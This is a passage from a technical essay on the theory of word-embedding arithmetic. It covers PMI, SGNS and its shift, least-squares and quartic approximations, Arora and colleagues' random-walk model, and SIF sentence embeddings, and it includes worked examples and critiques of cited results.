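| duke | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| tiara | −0.29 | 0 |
| beard | −0.29 | 0 |
| saucepan | −1.39 | −0.69 |

Their cosine is 0.97. This difference is far too small to be useful when real words reach cosines of 0.3 to 0.5.

Without centring, the ambiguity becomes a bias towards "or". The correct "or" vector, including the shift, is half the sum of the two raw SGNS vectors, so the raw sum points in exactly the same direction. The correct "and" vector, v_royal + v_man − v₀, points in a different direction. Raw sums should therefore favour a word that covers either meaning over one that combines both. Centring removes this bias but doesn't create one towards "and".

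The "and" and "or" vectors point in different directions when the two words have unequal frequencies. If "man" is ten times as frequent as "royal", the "or" vector gives "man" ten times the weight of "royal", while the "and" vector still weights them equally. If the centred vectors of the two words have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between "and" and "or" falls to 0.77.

### Whether length can tell them apart

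Even for equally frequent words, the "and" vector is twice as long as the "or" vector. The length of a word vector also has a meaning. Oyama and colleagues connect it with information gain, the KL divergence D(p(· | w) ‖ p), which measures how far seeing w changes our expectations about the words around it. On text8 it is 0.04 for "the" and above 10 for some rare technical and foreign words. When PMI is small, the divergence is about half the average of PMI², and replacing PMI with the inner product of centred vectors gives

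2 D(p(· | w) ‖ p) ≈ Σ p(c) [ (v_w − v̄) · (u_c − ū) ]²

The right-hand side is a squared length that gives more weight to directions along which the context vectors vary more. Even the unweighted squared length of uncentred SGNS vectors follows information gain closely. Among words that occur more than 1,000 times in text8, a linear fit between the two accounts for 83% of the variation.

In the example, "royal" and "man" each have an information gain of 0.13. The gain is 0.26 for "royal and man" and 0.07 for "royal or man". A word that means both things at once should thus be more informative than either word alone, and a word that can mean either should be less informative. To take length into account, one could search for the nearest word by distance between centred vectors instead of by cosine.

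Adding the vectors would work only if the two words supplied independent information. "Royal" and "regal" have nearly the same vector, so their sum is about twice as long as either. But "royal and regal" means hardly more than "royal", and its vector should be about as long as the vector for "royal or regal".

The length of a word's vector also depends on how often the word occurs. Wilson and Schakel replaced a word throughout their corpus with several made-up tokens that shared its contexts but differed in frequency, and the more frequent tokens got longer CBOW vectors. When they kept the frequency fixed and scattered a larger share of a token's occurrences at random, its vector became shorter. Oyama and colleagues found an opposite bias, in which rare words have high measured information gain even in a corpus whose words have been shuffled into random order. This happens because a rare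 word has few observed contexts, which differ from the overall distribution by chance. To correct for this, they subtract a baseline estimated from words of similar frequency.

Their closest test to the "and"/"or" question uses pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat. The general word resembles an "or" of its specific cases, so it should have the shorter vector. To control for frequency, Oyama and colleagues gave equal weight to pairs in which the general word was more frequent and pairs in which it was less frequent. Choosing the word with the smaller squared length identified the general word in 59.5% of cases, and in 68.8% after the correction for frequency, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling "and" from "or" for a particular sum may be easier, since the predicted lengths differ by a factor of two, but the test compared only single words, not sums.

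## What survives in a few hundred dimensions

The explanation applies to trained embeddings only if the relation between the PMI vectors of "royal", "man" and "king" survives a compression that discards more than 99% of their dimensions. Whether it does depends on how the training method compresses the vectors.

### Projection by least squares

The simplest method is least squares. Let U be the matrix of context vectors, with one row for each context word, and keep it fixed. For each target word w, least squares chooses the vector v_w that minimises

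Σ ( v_w · u_c − PMI(w, c) )²

where the sum runs over all context words. Setting the derivative to zero gives UᵀU v_w = Uᵀ PMI_w, where PMI_w is the PMI vector of w and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. If the context vectors span the space, UᵀU has an inverse, so

v_w = U⁺ PMI_w, with U⁺ = (UᵀU)⁻¹ Uᵀ

The matrix U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of U. It is the same for every word, and multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves sums:

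U⁺ (PMI_royal + PMI_man) = v_royal + v_man

This holds however few dimensions there are. In the example with four context words, we can use a single dimension by giving "duke" the context vector 1, "saucepan" −1, and both "tiara" and "beard" 0. Least squares then sets each word's vector to half the difference between its PMI with "duke" and its PMI with "saucepan". "Royal" and "man" get 0.55 each, and "king" gets their sum, 1.10.

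SGNS does not work this way. Allen and colleagues write out the condition that its target vectors satisfy when training has converged:

Σ [ p(w, c) + k p(w) p(c) ] × [ σ(PMI(w, c) − log k) − σ(v_w · u_c) ] u_c = 0

The second bracket is the error for each context word, and the first is the weight on that error. The sigmoid makes the errors non-linear. The weights add a second non-linearity because they depend on w, so each word has its own projection. In the one-dimensional example with k = 1, SGNS gives "royal" and "man" 0.51 each, but it gives "king" 0.96 rather than their sum, 1.02.

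The difference is small here, and it would vanish if there were enough dimensions to reproduce all three PMI vectors exactly, because every error would then be zero and the weights would not matter. The non-linearity therefore affects only the part of the PMI vectors that the compression does not fit.

Allen and Hospedales deal with the problem by assuming that the map from PMI vectors to embeddings approximately preserves addition, and they note that least squares does so exactly. They treat a proof for SGNS as outside the scope of their paper and rely partly on the observation that trained vectors behave linearly. This step is somewhat circular, since that linear behaviour is what the theory is meant to explain. The argument needs the same assumption for GloVe. Allen and colleagues describe GloVe's projection as linear, but they set aside its weights, which also differ from word to word.

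### Errors in the discarded directions

Levy and Goldberg's corpus has 189,533 context words, so with 300-dimensional embeddings the pseudo-inverse maps 189,233 independent directions to zero. Any error in those directions disappears from the embeddings, which is how compression produces the false positives that Allen and Hospedales warn about.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose "empress" has the same PMI as "king" with "duke" and "saucepan", but is 1.4 times as frequent as usual near "tiara" and 0.1 times as frequent near "beard", while "king" is 0.75 times as frequent as usual near both. The projection ignores "tiara" and "beard", so "empress" gets the same value as "king", 1.10, and "royal" + "man" matches "empress" as closely as it matches "king".

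Constant errors can also disappear. Adding t to every entry of a PMI vector moves the embedding by t (UᵀU)⁻¹ Σ u_c, which is zero if the context vectors sum to zero. They do in the example, so neither the shift nor the constant τ in the dependence error would affect the embedding there.

The information lost with a given number of dimensions depends on the rank of the PMI matrix, which is the number of dimensions needed to reproduce it exactly. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, calculates the rank for a simple model of text in which each document mixes K topics and draws its words independently from the mixture. In this model, the matrix of ratios p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)), with 1 subtracted from each entry, has rank K − 1, so 50 topics need only 49 dimensions. But PMI is the logarithm of the ratio, and taking logarithms generally raises the rank to the size of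 the vocabulary.

The ratios compress exactly in this model, but they multiply when words combine. "Duke" has an excess ratio of 0.5 with "royal" and 0.5 with "man", but 1.25 with "king", rather than 1. Taking the logarithm makes the values add, but they no longer compress exactly. In simulations, Freyaldenhoven found that the SGNS target was still approximately low-rank, so a moderate number of dimensions may capture most of it.

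### Which relations a linear projection keeps

Allen and colleagues classify the relations between PMI vectors by the arithmetic they involve. The difference between the PMI vectors of words w and w′ has the entry log [ p(c | w) / p(c | w′) ] for each context word c, and it is small when the two words are similar. Paraphrases involve a sum, and analogies involve a sum and a difference. A linear projection preserves all these relations because they are additive.

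Projecting PMI vectors down to a few hundred dimensions doesn't preserve their lengths or the angles between them. Allen and colleagues find no obvious meaning in the distance between two embeddings, and no immediate one in their cosine. They argue only informally that related words have a high cosine because they share many positive PMI values and so point in similar directions. If v_king equals v_royal + v_man exactly, any linear projection preserves the equality, but if the two are only close, the projection influences which word has the highest cosine with the sum.

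To test whether a linear projection helps in practice, they trained 500-dimensional vectors on text8 with the SGNS loss and with least squares. The first two scores below measure agreement with human ratings of how related or similar two words are, and the third is accuracy on analogies.

| Loss | Vectors per word | Relatedness | Similarity | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | two | 0.628 | 0.703 | 28.3% |
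| Least squares | two | 0.727 | 0.791 | 42.5% |
| Least squares | one, shared | 0.721 | 0.786 | 41.1% |

Least squares did better on every test. But it also dropped the frequency weights of the SGNS loss, so the gain may not come from linearity alone. None of these tests involved adding two word vectors to find a third word.

### Why each word needs two vectors

Target and context words play the same part in the co-occurrence counts, so one might expect v_w and u_w to be equal. Several theories assume that they are. But if inner products equal PMI, this is possible only when the PMI matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that

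Σ x_w x_c PMI(w, c) ≥ 0

for every choice of numbers x_w, one for each word, where the sum runs over all pairs of words. The reason is that if PMI(w, c) = v_w · v_c, the sum equals the squared length of the vector Σ x_w v_w, and a squared length cannot be negative.

Real text violates the condition. "Hong" usually appears next to "Kong" but rarely next to another "Hong". As a made-up example, suppose each word has a PMI of 0 with itself and 1 with the other. Setting x to 1 for "Hong" and −1 for "Kong" then makes the sum −2. If each word had only one vector, the squared distance between the two vectors would have to be −2, which is impossible.

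Two vectors per word solve the problem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if none of its eigenvalues is negative. The matrix for "Hong" and "Kong" has the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Allen and colleagues show that target and context vectors can then be the same except for a change of sign in each coordinate that belongs to a negative eigenvalue:

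| Word | Target vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|
| Hong | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Kong | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The target vector of "Hong" has an inner product of 1 with the context vector of "Kong" and 0 with its own context vector, as required. The target vectors of "Hong" and "Kong" are at right angles, even though the words tend to occur together. Comparing two target vectors therefore measures something other than PMI. Allen and colleagues cite a study in which the target vectors closest to that of "house" belonged to similar words such as "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", while the closest context vectors belonged to related words such as "barn" and "kitchen".

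Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, derive from assumptions about text and word vectors that the PMI matrix resembles a random symmetric matrix. Such a matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so about half the coordinates should change sign between a word's vector and its context vector. Karkada and colleagues found a nearly even split across the whole matrix on Wikipedia, counting 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues in a 10,000-word matrix that closely approximates PMI. But embeddings keep only the few hundred directions with the largest eigenvalues, and these need not split evenly between positive and negative. In the text8 experiment, forcing each word to have a single vector lowered analogy accuracy only from 42.5% to 41.1%.

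The pattern of sign changes is also just one of many solutions. If we multiply every target vector by an invertible matrix and adjust the context vectors to compensate, all inner products between target and context vectors stay the same. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, get the sign-change solution by assuming that the context vectors start training as a rotated copy of the target vectors. Exact sums hold in all these solutions, but the cosines between vectors vary from one solution to another.

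### The cone

Trained SGNS vectors show the change of sign very clearly along one direction, where Mimno and Thompson found that the target and context vectors point opposite ways. The target vectors form a narrow cone around this direction. Flipping the sign of some coordinates makes most of the target vectors' entries positive. Replacing the remaining negative entries with zero lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings only from 0.556 to 0.542 on one test and from 0.283 to 0.276 on another.

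We can calculate the shift's contribution to this cone. Subtracting log k from every cell of the PMI matrix adds a matrix whose entries are all −log k. For a vocabulary of n words, this added matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, −n log k. One coordinate can therefore represent it, with the value √(log k) in every target vector and −√(log k) in every context vector. The value of √(log k) is 1.27 for k = 5 and 1.65 for k = 15. This fits the findings that the cone tightens as k grows and that window size and the number of dimensions matter much less. GloVe's biases can absorb a constant, and its vectors form no such cone.

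Mimno and Thompson also recorded the forces that hold the cone in place, using five random pairs for each real one. For the vector of "Tuesday", the average pull of a real context word settled at 0.693 and the average push of a random one at 0.138, about a fifth as much, so five pushes nearly balanced one pull. For "the", the values were 0.581 and 0.182, so the balance was less exact.

The context vectors point in roughly the same direction, so they don't add up to zero. The compression therefore cannot hide the shift in SGNS vectors the way it does in the one-dimensional example.

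### Which approximation SGNS learns

Levy and Goldberg's derivation gives the best inner products when there are enough dimensions, but not the best approximation when there are too few. Karkada and colleagues argue that this approximation differs from the least-squares approximation of the PMI matrix, because PMI falls towards minus infinity as co-occurrences approach zero. If a pair occurs once where chance predicts 100 times, its PMI is −4.6, and its squared PMI is 44 times that of a pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts. Least squares therefore uses much of its limited capacity to fit such pairs. The SGNS loss, by contrast, barely changes once their inner products are low enough.

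Karkada and colleagues approximate the loss first and solve for the vectors afterwards. Near x = 0, the curve log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is the loss for a real pair, is close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. For a random pair the sign of x/2 changes. Let A and B be the weighted frequencies with which a pair occurs as a real and as a random pair. Doubling the loss and dropping the constant leaves

(A + B) x²/4 − (A − B) x

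This is quadratic in the inner product x, and of fourth degree in the entries of the vectors, hence the name "quartic approximation". Its minimum is at

M* = (A − B) / [ (A + B)/2 ]

With equal weights on real and random pairs, A is proportional to p(w, c) and B to p(w) p(c). M* is then the difference between the observed and the expected frequency, divided by their average. It never leaves the range from −2 to 2:

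| Observed ÷ expected | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −1.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

For weak associations, M* is almost the same as PMI. Expanding PMI in powers of M* gives PMI = M* + M*³/12 + …, so the two first differ in the cubic term.

Completing the square turns the approximate loss into (A + B)/4 × (x − M*)², plus a constant. If A + B is the same for every pair, training amounts to an unweighted least-squares fit to M*. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best d-dimensional vectors are then built from the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, as long as these eigenvalues are not negative. A word's coordinate for each eigenvector is the word's entry in it times the square root of the eigenvalue. The solution is unique up to a rotation of all the vectors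 together.

If the vectors start very small, training adds these directions one at a time, largest eigenvalue first. The spread of the words along a direction with eigenvalue λ stays tiny, then rises quickly to λ after a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/s), where s is the initial spread. With s = 0.001, this takes 0.92 units of time for λ = 10 and 1.70 for λ = 5. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first three directions concerned biography, government and geography, while the words closest to directions around the hundredth had no recognisable theme.

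Karkada and colleagues found that differences such as "man" − "woman" depend mostly on a few of the leading directions, and that later directions add noise. As the number of dimensions grew, the cosine between the predicted and correct answers to an analogy fell sharply. Accuracy still often held up, because the prediction's cosines with competing words fell too.

### What this means for sums

In this solvable model, the linearity that Allen and Hospedales assume holds exactly. Each coordinate of a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the word's row in M*, so if the rows of two words add up to the row of a third, their vectors add up to the third word's vector. The non-linearity is instead in the target, M*, which is not quite additive.

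This makes little difference for weak associations. "Duke" has an M* of 0.40 with each of "royal" and "man", and the sum, 0.80, is close to its M* of 0.77 with "king". But if a context word is 20 times as frequent as usual near each of two words, it should be 400 times as frequent near their conjunction. That corresponds to an M* of 1.99, while adding the two words' M* values gives 3.62. If SGNS behaves like this model, sums of its vectors exaggerate the strongest associations relative to the weak ones.

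Karkada and colleagues tested the model on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions. The last two columns give correlations with human ratings of word similarity on two standard tests, MEN and WordSim-353. "Factorised" means they computed the best least-squares approximation without training.

| Method | Analogies | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
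| Quartic loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M*, factorised | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PMI with negative values set to 0, factorised | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

M* comes within two points of word2vec on analogies, and its directions match word2vec's more closely than positive PMI's do. The first four methods score almost the same on the similarity tests, so the choice of target matters mainly for vector arithmetic.

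The 8.4% for PMI seems to contradict the text8 experiment, where least squares on PMI beat SGNS. The results most likely differ because the two experiments handled pairs with few or no co-occurrences differently. Setting all negative values to zero alone raises accuracy from 8.4% to 50.6%, so the result depends heavily on the values assigned to those pairs. The corpora also differed in size by a factor of more than 100.

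The theory is restricted to models with a single vector per word, although the 2026 paper extends it to separate target and context vectors. It also requires weights that make A + B constant. The main experiments met this condition by weighting each pair by 1 / (p(w, c) + p(w) p(c)). Word2vec's deletion of frequent words has a similar flattening effect, but its noise exponent of 0.75 treats target and context words differently, and the theory does not cover it. Finding the best approximation for arbitrary weights is computationally intractable in general. When Karkada and colleagues changed word2vec's loss and weights separately, the quartic loss hardly altered the course of training, and the weights accounted for the clean separation into steps.

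### Measured inner products

One can also check directly how far trained inner products are from PMI. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* does this with 100-dimensional vectors trained on the Brown corpus, for six values of k from 1 to 20 and 15 random starts each. For 21 word pairs, it computes v_w · u_c + log k and fits a straight line:

v_w · u_c + log k ≈ 0.71 PMI + 1.57 log k + 1.57

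The paper compares this with a theoretical line in which PMI and log k both have a coefficient of 1. That is a mistake about the sign. Levy and Goldberg's result is v_w · u_c = PMI − log k, so adding log k to the inner product should leave PMI alone, and the coefficient of log k on the right should be 0. Moving log k back to the right-hand side gives

v_w · u_c ≈ 0.71 PMI + 0.57 log k + 1.57

According to the theory, inner products should fall as k grows, but here they rise, so the departure from the theory is larger than the paper reports. It is also hard to believe that this is a general property of SGNS. For two independent words and k = 20, the line gives an inner product of about 3.3, so the model assigns a 96% probability to the pair being real, although 20 out of 21 such pairs in training are random. The result also conflicts with Mimno and Thompson's vectors, whose inner products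 are almost entirely negative.

The Brown corpus has only about a million words, and the vectors trained on it answered no more than 1.6% of analogy questions correctly. The evidence that the coefficient of PMI is below 1 is also weak. The coefficient's standard error is 0.13, and when the line is fitted without a constant term, the coefficient is 0.80 and no longer differs significantly from 1.

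We should expect some weakening with 100 dimensions. If we regress the fitted values from a least-squares projection on PMI over all pairs, using a line through the origin, the slope equals the share of the total squared PMI that the projection keeps. The paper also reprints Levy and Goldberg's figures for fewer dimensions. With k = 5, the gap between the trained SGNS objective and its optimum rose from about 7% at 1,000 dimensions to 36% at 500 and 39% at 100.

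A coefficient below 1 would not by itself harm addition. If every inner product were 0.71 times the PMI, the vector for "king" and the sum of the vectors for "royal" and "man" would shrink by the same factor. An added constant such as 1.57 does more harm, for the same reason the shift does.

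## Text as a random walk: the theory of Arora and colleagues

In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) assume that a random process writes the text and that each word already has a vector of a few hundred dimensions, which determines when the process uses it. They prove that the PMI of two words in such text is approximately an inner product of their vectors. The theories of Gittens and colleagues and of Allen and Hospedales start from word probabilities instead, so they have to assume that their results still hold when the vectors are compressed to a few hundred dimensions in training. Arora, Li and colleagues don't need that assumption because the vectors in their model have low dimension from the start.

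### A drifting discourse vector

At every point, the text is about something, and a hidden vector h, the discourse vector, represents what that is. An early version of the paper, *Random Walks on Context Spaces* (2015), gives the example of a coordinate for gender. When it is positive, words such as "he", "king" and "man" become more likely, and when it is negative, "she", "queen" and "woman" do. The probability that the process writes word w is

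p(w | h) = exp(v_w · h) / Z_h, with Z_h = Σ exp(v_x · h)

where the sum runs over all words x in the vocabulary. After each word, the discourse vector takes a small random step. Neighbouring words therefore come from almost the same discourse, and this is the only reason why some words occur together more often than others. Large jumps, such as a change of subject, do no harm if they are rare, because they affect few pairs.

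Skip-gram uses the central word to predict its neighbours. The random-walk model instead draws each word independently given the discourse vector, so no word influences any other and word order does not matter. Each word also has only one vector.

The proof needs some assumptions about the vectors. The discourse vector has length 1, and over a long text it visits all directions equally often. No step is longer than ε₂/√d, where ε₂ is a small number. The word vectors are isotropic, meaning their directions are random and evenly spread. Their lengths vary, but none exceeds a fixed multiple of √d, and the paper suggests a multiple of about 5.

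### From the discourse vector to PMI

The sum Z_h is the main obstacle, because it has a term for every word and changes with h. For a fixed h, Z_h adds up thousands of independent random terms, so it lies close to its average. The word vectors are isotropic, meaning they favour no direction, so this average depends only on the length of h, which is always 1. Z_h is therefore nearly the same number Z for almost every discourse vector. The proof takes some work because exponentials can be very large, so a few words could dominate the sum.

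Now take two neighbouring words, w and w′, written under the discourse vectors h and h′. Their joint probability is the average of p(w | h) p(w′ | h′) over all positions in the text. We can replace both normalising sums by Z. We can also replace h′ by h, because a step of at most ε₂/√d changes an inner product with a vector of length 5√d by at most 5ε₂. This leaves

p(w, w′) ≈ average of exp((v_w + v_w′) · h) / Z²

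The two vectors now appear as a sum, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

To compute the average, let X be the inner product of a fixed vector a with a random h of length 1. In many dimensions, X follows almost exactly a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² = |a|²/d. The average of e^X weights e^X by the bell curve, which is proportional to exp(−X²/2σ²). The exponents combine to

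X − X²/(2σ²) = σ²/2 − (X − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term describes the same bell curve moved to the right by σ², and its total area is still 1. Only the constant remains, so the average of e^X is exp(σ²/2), or exp(|a|²/2d). Setting a to v_w + v_w′ for the pair, and to v_w for a single word, gives the theorem:

log p(w, w′) = |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z ± ε

log p(w) = |v_w|² / 2d − log Z ± ε

Since |v_w + v_w′|² equals |v_w|² + |v_w′|² + 2 v_w · v_w′, subtracting the logarithms of the two word probabilities cancels the squared lengths and both copies of log Z:

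PMI(w, w′) = v_w · v_w′ / d ± O(ε)

Ma, a coauthor, explains in lecture slides that in this model a vector's length determines the word's frequency and its direction determines the meaning. A word with a vector of length 2√d is about 4.5 times as frequent as one with a vector of length √d. Two words with vectors of length √d at an angle of 60° have a PMI of 0.5, so they occur together 1.65 times as often as they would by chance.

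The error ε has three sources:

| Approximation | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| The normalising sum is the same for every discourse vector | about 1/√n, for n words in the vocabulary |
| The inner product with a random direction is Gaussian | about 1/d |
| The discourse vector stands still between the two words | about ε₂ |

The first two error sizes leave out constants and powers of logarithms, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for a real vocabulary. The errors also matter more for PMI than for the joint probability. The formula for the log joint probability uses the squared length of v_w + v_w′ divided by 2d, which is typically around 1. But two random word vectors of length √d have a PMI of only about 1/√d, or 0.06 in 300 dimensions, and an error of similar size could obscure it.

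The theorem concerns adjacent words. For windows of q words, Arora and colleagues add log(q(q − 1)/2) to the PMI (3.8 for ten words) and call this consistent with the shift in SGNS. The resemblance is superficial, because the shift log k does not depend on the window, while their term comes from the number of pairs of positions in it, which is 45 for ten words. Their term disappears if we define p(w, w′) as a share of all pairs.

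### A sum as a guess about the topic

Suppose we see several words in a short window and want to know what the text is about. If the discourse vector stays the same throughout the window, the probability of the words is

p(w₁, …, w_m | h) = exp((v_w₁ + … + v_w_m) · h) / Z^m

All discourse vectors are equally likely in advance, so the most probable one is the h that makes this expression largest. Among vectors of length 1, it is the one that points in the same direction as the sum of the word vectors. Arora and colleagues use this to explain why CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words. The average points towards the best guess about the discourse, which determines which words are likely to come next.

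On this reading, the vector for "royal" + "man" represents the likely topic of a passage that contains both words. The nearest words are typical of that topic but need not combine the two meanings. This would explain some near misses, such as "Moscow" coming ahead of "Volga River" for "Russian" + "river", since Moscow fits a passage about Russia and its rivers.

The model also supports the conjunctive reading, up to a point. Applying the same averaging to three words in a window, and dividing by the probability of two of them, gives

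p(x | w₁, w₂) ≈ p(x) exp((v_w₁ + v_w₂) · v_x / d)

Near a single word w, the probability of x is p(x) exp(v_w · v_x / d). A word whose vector equalled the sum of the pair's vectors would therefore induce the same distribution as the pair, which is what Allen and Hospedales require of a paraphrase.

The result does not require w₁ and w₂ to be independent. In the notation of Allen and Hospedales, σ_c measures the dependence of the two words near a context word c, and τ measures their dependence overall. In this model, both equal v_w₁ · v_w₂ / d for every c, so they cancel for every pair of words. Allen and Hospedales thought that such cancellation could happen only by chance.

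The topic reading requires that words be independent given the discourse, that the normalising sum be constant, and that no topic be preferred in advance. The conjunctive reading also requires the Gaussian average, because the logarithm of a joint probability depends on a squared length only under that average, and a squared length contains no interactions among three words.

An example with only two topics shows the difference. Suppose half of all text is about monarchy and half about cookery, and that "throne", "crown" and "duke" are each 7.4 times as frequent in the first half as in the second. Seeing "throne" then makes "duke" 1.58 times as likely as usual, and so does seeing "crown". Adding the PMI values predicts a factor of 1.58², or 2.50, for "duke" near both. The true factor is 1.73, and it would be only 1.76 even if we knew the text was about monarchy. The sum points to the right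 topic but is too large, because the second word mostly repeats the evidence from the first. This fits a finding by Paperno and Baroni (2016), cited by Allen, that adding the two words' PMI values overestimated the PMI of the phrase in 92% of the adjective–noun examples they considered.

Word frequency limits the conjunctive reading further. If the vector for "king" were exactly the sum of those for "royal" and "man", its length would determine how common "king" is. When "royal" and "man" have a PMI of 0, the theorem gives

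p(king) = Z p(royal) p(man)

In this model Z is at least the number of words in the vocabulary, which was 68,430 in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. If "royal" makes up one word in 10,000 and "man" one in 1,000, "king" would have to make up at least 0.7% of the text, seven times as much as "man", for its vector to equal the sum of theirs. At a realistic frequency, the vector for "king" can point in the same direction as the sum, but it must be much shorter. A search by cosine would still find it, but its PMI values would all be scaled down by the same factor relative to the sum's, so its induced distribution would not match that of the pair.

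### Weighted sentence averages

If a sum of word vectors estimates the topic, it should also serve as a vector for a whole sentence. In practice, plain sums give too much influence to words such as "the", which occur in text on every topic. Arora, Liang and Ma addressed this in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* (2017) by changing the model so that some words appear regardless of the discourse:

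p(w | h) = α p(w) + (1 − α) exp(v_w · h) / Z

With probability α, the process draws a word according to its overall frequency; otherwise, it draws one according to the discourse vector. The word "the" can therefore be frequent without having a long vector, and its appearance in a sentence is weak evidence about the topic.

To find the most probable h, they approximate the logarithm of this probability by a straight line near h = 0. Its slope is the word vector multiplied by

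a / (a + p(w)), with a = (1 − α) / (αZ)

The best guess for h therefore points along a weighted sum of the word vectors. This weighting is called smooth inverse frequency (SIF). With a = 0.001, "the", which makes up 5.9% of the text, gets a weight of 0.017, while a word that makes up one in 100,000 gets 0.99. The model also includes a common discourse vector that influences every sentence. To remove its influence, the method deletes the main direction in which the sentence vectors vary.

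Among other objections, Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2019) argue in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* that the model practically ignores the discourse. They note that the best values of a lie between 0.0001 and 0.001, and calculate that α must then exceed 0.99999999 for a vocabulary of 100,000 words. But by the definition of a, (1 − α)/α equals a times Z, and their bound mistakenly requires dividing a by Z. Since Z is at least 100,000, the ratio is at least 10 and α is at most 9%, so the process follows the discourse at least 91% of the time.

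Karipbayeva and colleagues are right to object to the straight-line approximation. The approximation is accurate only when h is close to zero, but the method then chooses h from vectors of length 1. For a word vector of length √d, the inner product with such an h is typically around 1 or −1. At 1, the exponential is about 2.7, while the approximation gives 2. They show that a different model, with the weight inside the exponential, gives the same weighted sum without the approximation. They doubt that this model describes text well, because word vectors built from it scored slightly lower than vectors built from shifted PMI, at 61.2 against 65.1 on word similarity and 27.1% against 29.6% on analogies.

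Karipbayeva and colleagues found that the weighted averages beat plain averages on standard tests of sentence similarity, using both GloVe and SGNS vectors. Deleting the main direction from both kinds of average narrowed the gap, but the weighted averages still scored significantly higher. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes a successor called uSIF, which avoids tuning a constant and bases the weights on vector length as well as word frequency. The success of these methods supports the topic reading, although giving less weight to common words would probably help under many other theories too.

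### Tests on Wikipedia

To test the theory, Arora and colleagues trained vectors on about 3 billion words of Wikipedia, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. They derived their training method from the theorem. It chooses vectors to minimise

Σ min(n(w, w′), 100) × ( log n(w, w′) − |v_w + v_w′|² − C )²

where n(w, w′) is the number of times the two words occur within ten words of each other, C is a constant, and the vectors absorb the factor 1/2d. Multiplying out the squared length shows that this is close to GloVe, except that the squared lengths of the vectors replace GloVe's free biases. On a standard set of analogy questions, the vectors reached 71%, compared with 73% for GloVe and 70% for skip-gram.

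The average error was 5% when they fitted joint counts in this way and 17% when they fitted PMI by inner products. The theorem predicts larger errors for PMI, but the explanation of additivity depends on the equation with the 17% error.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the normalising sum Z_h is roughly constant by computing it for 1,000 random directions. For their own vectors, most values lay between 0.9 and 1.1 times the average. The sum also varied little across directions for word2vec and GloVe vectors, and it varied least for GloVe and CBOW.

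This test is rather easy to pass. They set the length of h to 4 divided by the average length of a word vector. In 300 dimensions, the inner product of such an h with a typical word vector is only about 0.23 in size, so most of the exponentials are near 1 whatever the direction of h. Even a strong departure from isotropy would barely change Z_h. In the skip-gram vectors that Mu and Viswanath measured, the average vector was about half as long as a typical word vector, and a shared component of that size would typically change Z_h by only about 12%. The test also uses random directions, so it does not test the directions in which many words lie, which the discourse vectors of real text probably favour.

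The theorem also predicts a linear relation between the squared length of a word's vector and the logarithm of the word's frequency. For the vectors of Arora and colleagues, the correlation was 0.75. This is weaker support than it seems, because their training method has no biases, so only a vector's length can encode the word's frequency. GloVe can encode frequency in either lengths or biases. Its best fit could still show the predicted relation if text followed the model, but Arora and colleagues found a much weaker correlation in the other embeddings. They suggest that the extra free parameters of those methods give the vectors other properties.

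### Frequent and rare words

In other embeddings, rarer words can have longer vectors. Oyama and colleagues found that the squared length of SGNS vectors follows information gain, which is far higher for rare technical words than for "the". One could reply that SGNS stores frequency differently and that its vectors are not the model's hidden vectors.

This reply does not fully answer the objection, because the model also predicts something about the text itself. A rare word must have a short vector, and a short vector has a small inner product with every other vector, so rare words should have only weak associations. But in real text they tend to have the strongest associations, since a technical term occurs almost exclusively among related words. Small counts inflate the measured PMI of rare words, but they can hardly explain the whole difference.

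Very frequent words cause the opposite problem. According to the theorem, the probability that a word w occurs twice in a row is p(w)⁴ Z². For "the", with Z at 68,430, this gives an impossible probability of more than 50,000. The formula gives impossible values for any word that makes up more than about one in 1,700 words of the text. For such words, a single exponential can dominate the normalising sum, which is then no longer constant. Arora and colleagues suspect that words such as "the" do not fit their model, and suggest that this may be why limiting the weight of frequent pairs improves their results.

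### Isotropy and the spectrum of PMI

The narrow cone of SGNS vectors comes largely from the shift, so it is little evidence against isotropy in the hidden vectors that the model assumes. Arora and colleagues also weaken the isotropy assumption. Their theorem requires only a nearly constant normalising sum, which allows for clusters of related words that truly random vectors would not form.

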